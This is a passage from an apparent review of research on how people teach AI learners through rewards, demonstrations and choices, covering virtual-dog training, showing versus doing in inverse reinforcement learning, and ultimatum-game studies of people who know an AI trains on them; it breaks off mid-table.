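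The evidence about looking ahead is fairly good, because the Q-learners differed only in γ and success fell steadily as γ rose. But it shows only which learner was easiest to teach, and people's assumptions are just one possible reason. Another is that the effect of a reward is easier to work out when γ is 0, which would help even a teacher with no assumptions.

The evidence about the learning rate is weaker. No Q-learner had a different fixed value of α, so the conclusion rests on a comparison with the learner that averaged feedback, which Chuang and colleagues show is a Q-learner with γ = 0 and a learning rate that falls with experience. The task also favoured learners that forget quickly. Suppose a teacher has given a dog five rewards of +1 for going left and now wants to reverse the lesson. With γ = 0 and α = 0.9, a single punishment of −1 takes the estimate from about 1 to −0.8. With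 averaging, five punishments would only bring it to 0. A perfect teacher would avoid this by starting with tiny rewards, but most people probably wouldn't think of that.

The same feature may explain why action-signalling learners did badly here, after doing well in Ho and colleagues' experiments. The teacher had to reward a wrong step to move the dog away from the door. That reward is useful as an incentive, but it misleads a learner that treats rewards as signals of which actions are correct. The task forced people to use rewards as incentives, and they failed about half the time even with the easiest learner.

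The success rates also depend on Chuang and colleagues' decision to exclude 203 dogs that had learned the task in fewer steps than the best teacher needs. They attributed these successes to luck. But the best teacher needs 11 steps only on average, so it would sometimes finish sooner. If quick successes were more common with some learners than others, excluding them changed the comparison.

### Would people teach a program as they teach a dog?

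All the experiments by Ho and colleagues and by Chuang and colleagues, except the one with Alex, used a virtual dog, which may have influenced how people taught. The setting could have encouraged people to use rewards as signals, because people talk to dogs and one of the labels on Ho and colleagues' slider was "Good dog!" It could also have encouraged them to use rewards as incentives, because treats and shocks are familiar tools of dog training.

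The experiment with different slider labels makes it less likely that the words alone produced the result, and the experiment with Alex suggests that the result isn't limited to dogs. But people trained the dog and the child in separate experiments with different feedback options, and weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. People also expect both dogs and children to understand that they have pleased someone, which is the similarity that matters most here.

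A dog or a child may also have its own reasons to finish. People may imagine that a dog gets tired of walking or wants to be indoors. In the worked example, an effort of about 0.12 per step is enough to make going home the better choice, so rewards that create a cycle for the program may not create one for the dog the teacher imagines. The learners in these experiments had no such motives, and Ho and colleagues leave the question to future work.

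Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how people teach a learner presented as a robot or an AI system. People also used rewards to communicate with Sophie, a robot, but the kitchen game's instructions called the rewards "messages" and told players that "she sees the color and size of the message". This wording could have led them to treat rewards as a way of talking to her. People who are told that a program tries to maximize its total reward might use rewards more as incentives, but participants in these studies were not told this.

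## Doing a task or showing someone how it is done

Someone showing a child how to tie a shoe goes more slowly than someone tying it in a hurry, and exaggerates some movements and repeats others. People can use demonstrations as signals, just as trainers can use rewards. If they do, a learner may infer a different goal from someone showing a task than from someone just doing it.

In the main experiments, people took different paths when showing how to do a task than when simply doing it, and both an algorithm and human observers learned more from the paths meant to show the task. However, an algorithm that interprets a person's actions as teaching can make serious errors when the person is only doing the task.

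### From a path to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In the usual procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the program starts with a random policy. It compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstration, adjusts its estimate of the reward, and trains a new policy on that estimate, repeating these steps until its behaviour is close to the demonstrator's.

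With only a few candidate reward functions, Bayes' rule is enough. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, start with a person who is simply doing a task. She follows the standard human model, one action at a time:

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a) / λ),

where R is her reward function, Q*(s, a) is the best return she can still get after taking action *a* in state *s*, and λ is 1/β, so a larger λ means more random choices. The probability of a whole path *j* is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A learner who sees the path updates its beliefs:

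P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) · P(R).

A person who is showing the task chooses her path by how strongly it would convince this learner:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α.

A person showing the task picks a path at random when α = 0, and as α grows she almost always picks the most convincing path, the one that makes the goal easiest to infer. A person who is only doing the task looks for the path that best serves the goal.

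### A detour across the rug

Suppose the rug now lies to one side of the straight route from the kitchen to the desk. Each step still subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the desk adds 10. The person carrying the coffee knows that the rug is fine to walk on. The robot watching her assigns a 50% chance that it is fine and a 50% chance that stepping on it subtracts a further 4.

She can go straight to the desk in three steps without touching the rug, for a return of 7. Or she can take five steps, one of them on the rug, for a return of 5 if the rug is fine and 1 if it is off limits. To keep the arithmetic short, apply the formula to whole paths, with λ = 1. Someone who is just doing the task then takes the detour 12% of the time if the rug is fine and 0.25% of the time if it is off limits. The robot's belief that the rug is fine becomes

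- after the straight path, 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.998) ≈ 47%;
- after the detour, 0.1192 / (0.1192 + 0.0025) ≈ 98%.

After seeing the straight path, the robot is about as unsure of the person's goal as it was before. Taking the detour loses the person 2 points but almost rules out the rival goal, because someone who wanted to keep off the rug would hardly ever go out of her way to cross it. A person who is showing the robot how the task is done takes the detour 68% of the time with α = 1 and 98% of the time with α = 5.

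Showing someone how to reach a goal doesn't always require a longer path than just going there. If two paths to the goal are equally short, a person showing the way prefers the one she would be less likely to take if she were heading somewhere else. Ho and colleagues prove this for a small grid with two goals.

The detour helps only a learner that infers the goal. A robot trained by behavioural cloning, which copies actions, would carry every cup of coffee across the rug. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that if the learner only has to repeat the activity, the best demonstration is to do it normally. Showing is useful when the learner must apply the goal somewhere new.

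### Showing a partner where to go

In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk moved around a grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &. People in the Do group read "The reward is at location X" and earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the Show group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

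People in the Show group more often took paths that made their goal clear early, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. For example, someone heading for & could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first is clearer, because going right first is also a sensible way to reach #. On the three trials for each of % and &, the Show group took the clearer path 1.82 times on average and the Do group 1.05 times (p < 0.001). Judging from the test statistic, this is a large gap, roughly one standard deviation.

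The model predicted no difference for #, but people in the Show group changed direction more than once on 0.83 of the three trials, compared with 0.26 in the Do group (p = 0.03). The researchers looked for this difference only after noticing it in the recorded paths, so the result is weaker evidence. They suggest that people were trying to signal that they were heading directly for the corner.

### Showing which tiles are safe

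The second experiment is closer to reward learning, because the partner had to use the information elsewhere. The grid had a yellow goal worth 10 points, white tiles worth nothing, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these last three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions.

After practising, the 58 people whose data the researchers kept played one round with each reward function, always knowing which colours were safe. Each point earned them two cents. Half only had to play, while the other half also had to show a partner which colours were safe. The second group knew that the partner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

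| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were significant (p < 0.01). For returns to a tile, the published averages and standard errors imply a test statistic of about 5.8, but the published value is 2.82, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The difference would be significant with either value. People showing how to do the task walked through several safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and stepped back and forth between them. They earned as many points as people just doing the task, because extra steps on safe tiles did not lose them points.

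Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to Maximum-Likelihood IRL, an ordinary algorithm that assumes people are just doing the task. It estimates how good or bad each colour is by finding the values that make the observed path most likely. Its estimates were closer to the truth when the paths came from people showing how the task is done. The experiment provides good evidence that showing changes the demonstrations. The evidence that it changes the inferred goal is weaker, because the researchers present that result only in a graph, without a significance test. They did not train an agent on the estimated rewards, so the experiment provides no evidence about the agent's later behaviour.

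The exact cause of the change is also hard to identify. In both experiments, the Show group had an audience, a financial reason to help it, and an explicit instruction to show something. Telling people only that a learner is watching might change their behavior much less. In the Tetris experiment, a difference in role alone had no significant effect on how often people gave feedback. The Show group's audience was also a person, and people may demonstrate differently to a robot.

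### Human observers and a second task

In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the 464 recorded paths from the tile experiment to new people, who judged which colours were safe. Paths from the Show group raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5, which would, for example, raise accuracy from 80% to about 86%. The demonstrator's intention mattered more than the observer's belief about it, since telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14.

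These judgements and the reanalysis of the paths in *Communication in Action* are based on the same 58 demonstrators, so they do not replicate the original difference between showing and doing. The 2020 paper also includes a new experiment by the same research group, with 80 demonstrators and a different task. The grid had green "jumper" tiles that could carry a player two squares at once. Strong jumpers did so three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. Players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile and 1 point for every step. People in the Show group also gained or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind of jumper it was.

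People in the Show group jumped more often than people in the Do group, by about 0.7 jumps per round, and took more jumps that could land them on red. Even a failed risky jump is informative, because an observer can see that the player expected to clear the red tile. The extra risky jumps also show that people will accept losses to teach, at least when a right answer earns five times what a bad landing loses. Among 320 observers, demonstrations from the Show group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach made no detectable difference.

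### When the learner expects the wrong kind of person

If people show when they know they have a learner, it may make sense to build a robot that expects showing, but that robot can learn a false rule from someone who is only doing the task. In the rug example, the robot would replace P_doing with P_showing. With α = 5, its belief that the rug is fine falls to 2% after the straight path, because a teacher would have crossed the rug if that were allowed. If the person was only walking to the desk, the robot is now 98% sure that the rug is off limits, even though no such rule exists.

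The opposite mistake is milder here. If the robot expects the person to be just doing the task, but they are showing how it is done, it is still 98% sure that the rug is fine after seeing the detour. After seeing the straight path, it remains undecided when it could have drawn a conclusion.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined this asymmetry in general. A *literal* human acts for the goal, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A *pedagogic* human tries to inform the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is doing this. Milli and Dragan prove that whenever the two share the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

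1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof compares each pair with the one ranked below it. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal human. A literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human.

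The step from the second pair to the third assumes that people never make a literal robot learn worse by trying to teach it. This may not hold if the teacher misunderstands the robot.

### Which error costs more

The ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case. A designer can't use it to determine which robot will do better on average, because that depends on how many people teach and how large the gaps are. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example.

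A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already in place, and the person will add one before the robot adds another. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone who wants the first shape must therefore put her block at the side, while someone who wants the second can put hers in either place.

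Seeing a block at the side doubles a literal robot's odds on the first shape. If *b* was its initial belief in that shape, its new belief is at most

2b / (1 + b),

however rational it assumes the person to be. If *b* is below a third, the new belief stays below a half. The robot puts its own block on top, and the person has no move that would get her the first shape. A pedagogic robot takes "side" to mean the first shape and "top" to mean the second, so a person who follows this code can always get what she wants.

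Now suppose that people want the first shape in a fifth of cases and that the robot starts with this belief. The rules of the example give these success rates:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pedagogic robot | 60% | 100% |

The 60% arises because a literal human who wants the second shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the wrong shape. These numbers fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the pedagogic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people teach.

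Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pedagogic robots respond more to people's actions and so give them more control, even when the robots' model of the human is inaccurate. That control is useful only to someone who knows the code or can discover it. They support their argument with proofs and simulations, which can't show how many people would know or discover the code.

### Real teachers do not follow the model

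Milli and Dragan had both robots guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one from the paths in Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were showing the task, though not significantly. On these data, a designer would have no reason to choose the pedagogic robot for either group.

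The pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem came from how real teachers differed from the model. One difference was that some of them hardly taught. The literal model better described 89.7% of people in the Do group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of people in the Show group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed.

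This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that the researchers did not identify. Milli and Dragan also tried giving the pedagogic robot a model that mixed teaching with literal action. The mixture predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's guesses did not improve.

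A model can predict behaviour well and still be poor at inferring goals. Milli and Dragan give an example with two equally likely goals and three behaviours, A, B and C. In their data, people with the first goal did A twice and B once, while people with the second goal did B twice and C four times. Under both models they compare, A proves the first goal and C proves the second, so only B is ambiguous.

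One model correctly gives people with the second goal a 1/3 chance of doing B and a 2/3 chance of doing C. The other swaps these two numbers. Both give people with the first goal a 1/3 chance of doing B. The recorded behaviour is four times as probable under the accurate model as under the inaccurate one. But when someone does B, the accurate model makes the two goals equally likely, while the inaccurate model gives the second goal a probability of 2/3. The second goal was the true one in two of the three cases of B, so the probability of getting all the goals right is 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the inaccurate one. The accurate model fits the behaviour better because it better predicts how often people do C, but this doesn't help to infer their goals because C already identifies the goal under either model.

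### Robots that seem to be learning

Demonstrators may also judge from a robot's behaviour whether it needs teaching. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, scripted cues such as gaze made the robot look as if it were learning during the interaction, though it was not. Teachers responded by changing their demonstrations, exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing.

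In another study in the review, the robot learned only after the session in both conditions, but in one condition it moved to a new position between trials. People who saw it move thought varied demonstrations were more important, and they gave more varied ones. The movement may have made the robot look like an active learner, but a new starting position also changes the demonstration directly. The review's 20 studies come from the reference list of one earlier paper, so the review is not systematic.

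A robot can also tell the person what it doesn't know. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so her distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. In their model, the probability of a path τ is

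P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention she gave it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability, so neglect and indifference look the same.

Merker and colleagues' program looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. It uses a language model to identify which features are likely to matter for the task. The person then receives an explanation, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and a request for more demonstrations. In a study with a physical robot arm, people who received such explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people who received no guidance or only watched the robot's behaviour.

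The explanation may also suggest an answer. Someone who had never cared about the laptop could take the robot's question as a hint to keep away from it, and the robot would then learn a preference that its question had created.

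## Bargaining when one's choices train an AI

In the last section's experiments, the people demonstrating a task knew that their moves would teach somebody. AI systems also learn from people who are doing something else, such as shopping or watching videos. Lauren Treiman, a doctoral student at Washington University in St. Louis, noticed that she swiped quickly past some videos so that the recommendation program would show her fewer like them. This led her to test whether people act differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices, according to *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a 2024 newspaper report reprinted by Government Technology.

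She and her supervisors, the computer scientist Chien-Ju Ho and the psychologist Wouter Kool, had people bargain over small sums of money. (This Ho is not the researcher behind the virtual dogs and coloured tiles.) People who believed they were training an AI rejected more low offers, even though this lost them money. There is good evidence that people's choices change, since the effect has appeared in each of the group's papers. It is much less certain why they change and what an AI should learn from it.

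### The game

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, here $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Both receive their shares if she accepts, and otherwise neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. One theory is that low offers make responders angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

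Each answer is the kind of comparison that reward learning uses. A responder who rejects $3 has chosen "nothing for either of us" over "$3 for me and $7 for you", and a program can infer from this how much she cares about money and about fairness.

### Training for oneself and for strangers

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) randomly assigned 110 people to train an AI and 103 to a control group. Everyone played 24 rounds online as the responder. The screen labelled the proposer as an AI in half the rounds and as another participant in the other half. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair.

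Both groups were told that they could return for a follow-up session within a few weeks. The training group was also told that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in that session. In every round, that group's screen showed a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI".

The training group accepted fewer unfair offers, but they may have done so to get better offers for themselves later. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told 127 people that they would meet the AI they trained and 107 that only other participants would meet it. A control group of 101 was told nothing about training. The table gives the published test results and the size of each significant gap in standard deviations (SD), calculated from those results.

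| Comparison | Unfair offers ($1 to $3) | Fair offers ($4 to $6) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training and control | Training group accepted fewer (t = 2.62, p = 0.01, about 0.36 SD) | No significant difference (p = 0.58) |
| Experiment 2: training for self and control | Training group accepted fewer (t = 4.67, p < 0.001, about 0.62 SD) | Training group accepted fewer (t = 3.55, p < 0.001, about 0.47 SD) |
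| Experiment 2: training for others and control | Training group accepted fewer (t = 4.99, p < 0.001, about 0.69 SD) | Training group accepted fewer (t = 2.08, p = 0.04, about 0.29 SD) |
| Experiment 2: training for self and for others | No significant difference (p = 0.69) | No significant difference (p = 0.18) |

The researchers preregistered both experiments. These tests treat each person, rather than each of the 24 answers, as one observation. The drop for fair offers in the second experiment seems to come mainly from offers of $4.

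People who trained the AI for others turned down unfair offers about as often as those who trained it for themselves. The 95% confidence interval rules out a gap of more than about 0.3 standard deviations. The result shows that people do not need to expect a personal benefit to change their behaviour. The two groups could still have had different motives, with those training it for themselves hoping for better offers and those training it for others being kind to strangers.

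Treiman and colleagues also suggest that people may have trained a fair AI for strangers in the hope that strangers would do the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which participants were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI after training. The results were very similar, which counts against both this explanation and the idea that people were protecting future players. Participants may want AI systems to be fair regardless of who meets them, or the mention of training may make them think about how one ought to play.

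### Offers from an AI and offers from a person

The training groups changed their behaviour because their answers would train an AI, and it mattered little whether an AI or a human had made the offer. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between AI and human proposers in either experiment, though one analysis of the first experiment came close to significance (p = 0.051).

Most earlier studies found that people accept unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their human proposers, shown only as an anonymous outline, were too impersonal to make participants angry. In some of the earlier studies, the proposer was an actor sitting across the table.

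Later studies by other researchers did find that people's behavior depended on the partner, but the effects went in more than one direction. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), responders demanded slightly more from an AI deciding on someone's behalf than from a human. Their lowest acceptable offer averaged 4.17 for the AI and 4.12 for the human, a gap of only about 0.03 standard deviations. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people who thought they faced an AI played in a more economically rational way. Such an effect could be small or depend on how the experiment presents the partner, so the 2023 experiments could have missed it.

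### What a proposer would learn

Suppose an AI proposer wants to keep as much money as possible and learns from responders how likely they are to accept each offer. The acceptance rates below are invented for illustration. The proposer's expected profit is the amount it keeps times the chance that the responder accepts.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accepted by unaware people | Expected profit | Accepted by people who know they are training | Expected profit |
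|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7 | 70% | $4.90 | 50% | $3.50 |
| $4 | $6 | 80% | $4.80 | 75% | $4.50 |
| $5 | $5 | 95% | $4.75 | 95% | $4.75 |

An AI trained on the unaware group offers $3, and one trained on the aware group offers $5. A much smaller difference between the groups would still change the offer. If the unaware group's acceptance of $3 fell below about 69%, the AI would earn more by offering $4. But if acceptance of $3 fell by 20 points from a higher level, say from 95% to 75%, the AI would keep offering $3 and earn $5.25 on average.

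A program that learns to *respond* on people's behalf would use the same answers differently. If it maximises a reward fitted to a 70% acceptance rate, it always accepts the $3, as with the polite and blunt answers. At a 50% rate, accepting and rejecting earn the same reward.

What the AI learns from a rejected offer also depends on its goal. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn, and they note that it might have learned to maximise its own earnings, to make fair offers or even to minimise the participants' earnings. Rejecting $3 would teach an AI that maximises its own earnings to avoid offering $3. An AI that minimises participants' earnings would instead learn to offer $3 again, because a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing. People who turned down low offers to make the AI fairer must have assumed, perhaps without thinking about it, that it was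 not trying to minimise their earnings.

The 2023 paper reports how people answered but doesn't compare AIs trained on the two groups' answers. The main findings of the later papers also concern people's choices. So the series gives evidence that the training data changes, but the change in the AI's offers is a plausible calculation.

### The webcam, the cents and the unexplained AI

The training group and the controls differed in more than what they knew about the AI. The webcam picture and the repeated message could have made the training group feel watched, and people who feel watched may play more fairly or try harder to do what they think the researchers want.

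Government Technology reports that when the researchers later removed the webcam icon from the screen, people training an AI were still willing to give up money to make it fairer. The icon is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But people who are told that an AI will learn from their answers still have a sense of an audience, because they know their answers are being recorded. A stricter control group would see the same reminders, but they would say that the researchers would use the offer in a report rather than to train an AI.

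Some evidence suggests that participants weren't simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The label "AI" or "human" appeared before every offer, so a participant looking for the study's purpose could easily have guessed that it was about treating the two differently, yet people treated them much the same. This evidence is limited because the message about training made it clearer than the labels did what was special about the task, and may have been a stronger hint about how to behave.

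Participants also gave up very little real money by rejecting unfair offers. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of the person's earnings from it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. Someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers lost about 5 cents on average. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), WashU's announcement of the next paper, says fairness cost participants "a few bucks". That amount is in game dollars, and at the 2023 rate of pay the real loss would be cents.

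Other research has found that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake. Treiman and colleagues proposed raising the stakes to find the point at which people stop giving up money to train a fair AI, but their later papers are about habit, deliberation and consent. Until someone tests larger sums, the results show only how people behave when rejecting an unfair offer costs them little.

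The later experiments gave participants more information about the AI's role. Participants in the 2024 paper were told they were training a proposer, and those in the 2025 paper a responder. In the first experiment of the 2026 paper, some people could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. People who know the AI's role still have to guess what it is trying to achieve when it makes an offer. Treiman and colleagues expected people to be more punitive towards an AI they knew was maximising its own rewards.

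### After the training had ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants again turned down more unfair offers when they believed they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. Two of the experiments used the same designs as the 2023 paper, so the two papers together provide fewer than seven different tests of the idea.

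The new finding came from a second session, in which the researchers invited people to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. People who had earlier trained one kept playing as they had before. Kool told Government Technology that they returned two or three days after a first session of only about five minutes.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new way of playing had become habitual. If so, a company could not recover people's ordinary behaviour by telling existing users that training had stopped. It would need data from people who had never believed they were training an AI.

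But a couple of dozen answers is not much repetition for forming a habit, which usually means a response that has become nearly automatic. People may have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent, or they may have doubted that the training was really over. The first session may also have prompted them to decide what split was fair, and they may have seen no reason to change their minds two days later. Those who had expected to meet the AI they trained may also have refused low offers out of disappointment that their lesson had failed.

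Returning was also voluntary. If people who cared about fairness were more likely to come back after training an AI than after ordinary play, some of the gap in the second session would reflect who returned. Comparing each returning player's answers in the two sessions would help rule this out.

### When fairness loses money twice

Someone who rejects low offers when training an AI proposer may be acting on principle or trying to earn more later. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, distinguished between these motives by changing the AI's job. In three experiments, some participants heard that they were training an AI to *respond* to proposals that they or other participants would make in a follow-up session.

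Someone who will later make offers to the AI herself profits from teaching it to accept everything. If it learns to accept $1, she can later offer that amount and keep $9, but if it learns to refuse anything below $4, she can keep at most $6. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore loses her money both in the current round and later, when she bargains with the AI she has trained.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. This is better evidence against a purely selfish explanation than the comparison between training for oneself and training for others, because here self-interest favored accepting the offers. The inference holds only if participants understood the switch. A participant who skimmed the instructions and thought she was training a proposer would have expected rejecting low offers to earn her more.

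Treiman and colleagues take the result as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI. In their account, rejecting an unfair offer is intuitive, and accepting it for the sake of present and future rewards is deliberate. This account omits a person who thinks carefully, sees that accepting would earn more, and rejects the offer because she does not want an AI to put up with unfair treatment. Researchers cannot distinguish her rejection from an angry reflex by the choice alone, though they might if they imposed time pressure or asked for reasons.

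### People who read the notice and people who did not

In the 2023 experiments, participants saw an on-screen reminder in every round that they were training an AI. Most people who train AI systems through their everyday choices get a consent notice instead. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) varied whether people could choose to take part in training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants.

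Most people agreed to the training, and most did not read the information about it. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data only when they engage with the information. The experiment offers limited support for this because people chose whether to read it. Those who open a notice about how an AI will treat future players may already care more than average about treating people fairly. Researchers would have to assign some people at random to read the notice to separate the effect of reading it from existing differences between those who choose to read it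 and those who don't.

Either way, the data would come from a mixture of people. If 20% of users read the notice and accept $3 half the time, while the other 80% accept it 70% of the time, the overall acceptance rate in the data is 66%. With the illustrative numbers above, that is low enough to move a profit-seeking proposer away from $3, even though most users have not changed their behaviour. The result is also consistent with the suspicion that a single sentence about the trainer's role was too weak to have a detectable effect in the Tetris experiment.

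### Distorted data or a request to the AI

The researchers mostly describe the change as a problem. The 2024 paper warns that it can lead an AI to perpetuate human biases and that people may form habits that differ from their normal behavior. But the paper also describes people as instilling "desired routines" into AI, which sounds more like a choice than a bias. People who reject $3 while training an AI may be misrepresenting how they bargain, or they may be showing how they want an AI to bargain.

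For an AI that has to predict people, the change distorts what it learns about them. In Government Technology, Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car trained by people who drive with special care because they know it is learning. In a city where drivers often rush through yellow lights, a car that expects everyone to stop could be dangerous. She suggests that it "might need to learn to run yellows". The car does need to predict accurately what other drivers will do, but that is not a reason for it to drive as they do.

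In the bargaining example, such a mistake hurts the proposer slightly and helps the responders much more. If the proposer learns from the aware group to offer $5, and then plays against people who respond as the unaware group did, it earns an average of $4.75 per game, 15 cents less than it would by offering $3. The responders also earn an average of $4.75, instead of $2.10. Although the AI has misjudged how people will respond to low offers, nearly everyone except its owner would prefer this result.

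If the purpose is to decide how an AI *should* treat people, there seems to be little reason to give more weight to the choices they make without knowing that they are training it. A person who accepts $3 may prefer it to nothing without approving of the offer. Once she knows that her answer will shape later offers, she can reasonably answer differently, because her answer is now also a kind of vote on those offers. The control group's choices are not a pure record of preference either, since they came from anonymous strangers playing for cents, and larger sums would probably have changed them.

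People who knew they were training an AI may not have thought through every choice. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and two members of the team suggest different explanations. In WashU's announcement, Treiman says that people "will intentionally change their behavior" when they know it will train an AI. Kool says in the same announcement that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers because it was easier. The results from the version in which nobody would meet the AI fit Kool's suggestion somewhat better, but only people who read the notice changed their behaviour, which fits Treiman's.

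People who think about how they want an AI to behave don't always teach it good behavior, either. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Even well-meaning trainers may disagree, since few decisions have a standard of fairness as clear as an even split of $10. People paid to judge a language model's answers face many decisions without such a clear standard.

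Researchers could learn more by asking people directly. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* recruited 2,508 people for a tree-harvesting task with an AI assistant and had them choose a principle for it to follow, either prioritising the worst-off group member or maximising the total harvest. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between lotteries, knowing their choices would be used to build an agent that would later make similar decisions for them, possibly for real money. They also wrote instructions for an agent and decided which kind of information to give it.

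In bargaining, too, a person who has just rejected $3 while training an AI responder could write down what it should do when it bargains for her. If she writes "turn down anything under $4", she probably rejected the $3 deliberately to show the AI what she wanted. But if she writes "take whatever they offer", an AI that learned only from her choices would not bargain the way she wants.

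## Steering how people compare two behaviours

In the bargaining experiments, people's choices changed as a side effect of learning that an AI would train on them, but researchers can also change people's answers on purpose. When people don't answer as a program's human model assumes, researchers usually look for a better model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tried to get people to answer as the model assumes. They did this openly, whereas critics in the Tetris experiment were misled about their role.

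People's answers changed a lot when they saw the relevant numbers, and usually when they practised using them. Rewording the question had a much weaker effect. The programs mostly learned better reward functions from the steered answers, but the answers that followed the steering most closely did not always produce the best reward functions.

### Three ways to score a clip

A participant sees two short clips of a vehicle and picks one. All three models in the paper give each clip σ a score *S* and use the same logistic curve as in the example of the polite and blunt answers, with *d* now the difference between the two scores. The models differ only in the score. *Partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the clip:

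S(σ) = Σ rₜ.

*Regret* measures how far each move falls short of the best available one. If V*(s) is the return from state *s* with perfect play, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action *a* first and playing perfectly afterwards, then

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

and the score is minus the regret. *Change in expected return* compares the vehicle's prospects before and after the clip:

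S(σ) = (Σ rₜ + V*(s_end)) − V*(s_start).

When nothing in the environment is random, the change in expected return equals minus the regret, so the two rules give the same answers. They can give different answers when outcomes are random. For example, a $2 lottery ticket that pays $100 one time in a hundred loses $1 on average. Not buying loses nothing, so the regret of buying is $1 whether or not the ticket wins. The change in expected return is +$98 for a winner and −$2 for a loser. Someone who judges by regret therefore prefers the person who kept their $2 to the person who won, while someone who judges by change in expected return prefers the winner.

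### Two coins or a better route

The paper's example is a delivery van that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the van starts six moves away, so the best possible return is 44. In one clip, it collects two coins in three moves but ends seven moves from the destination. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the destination and collects no coins.

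| | Coins | Straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
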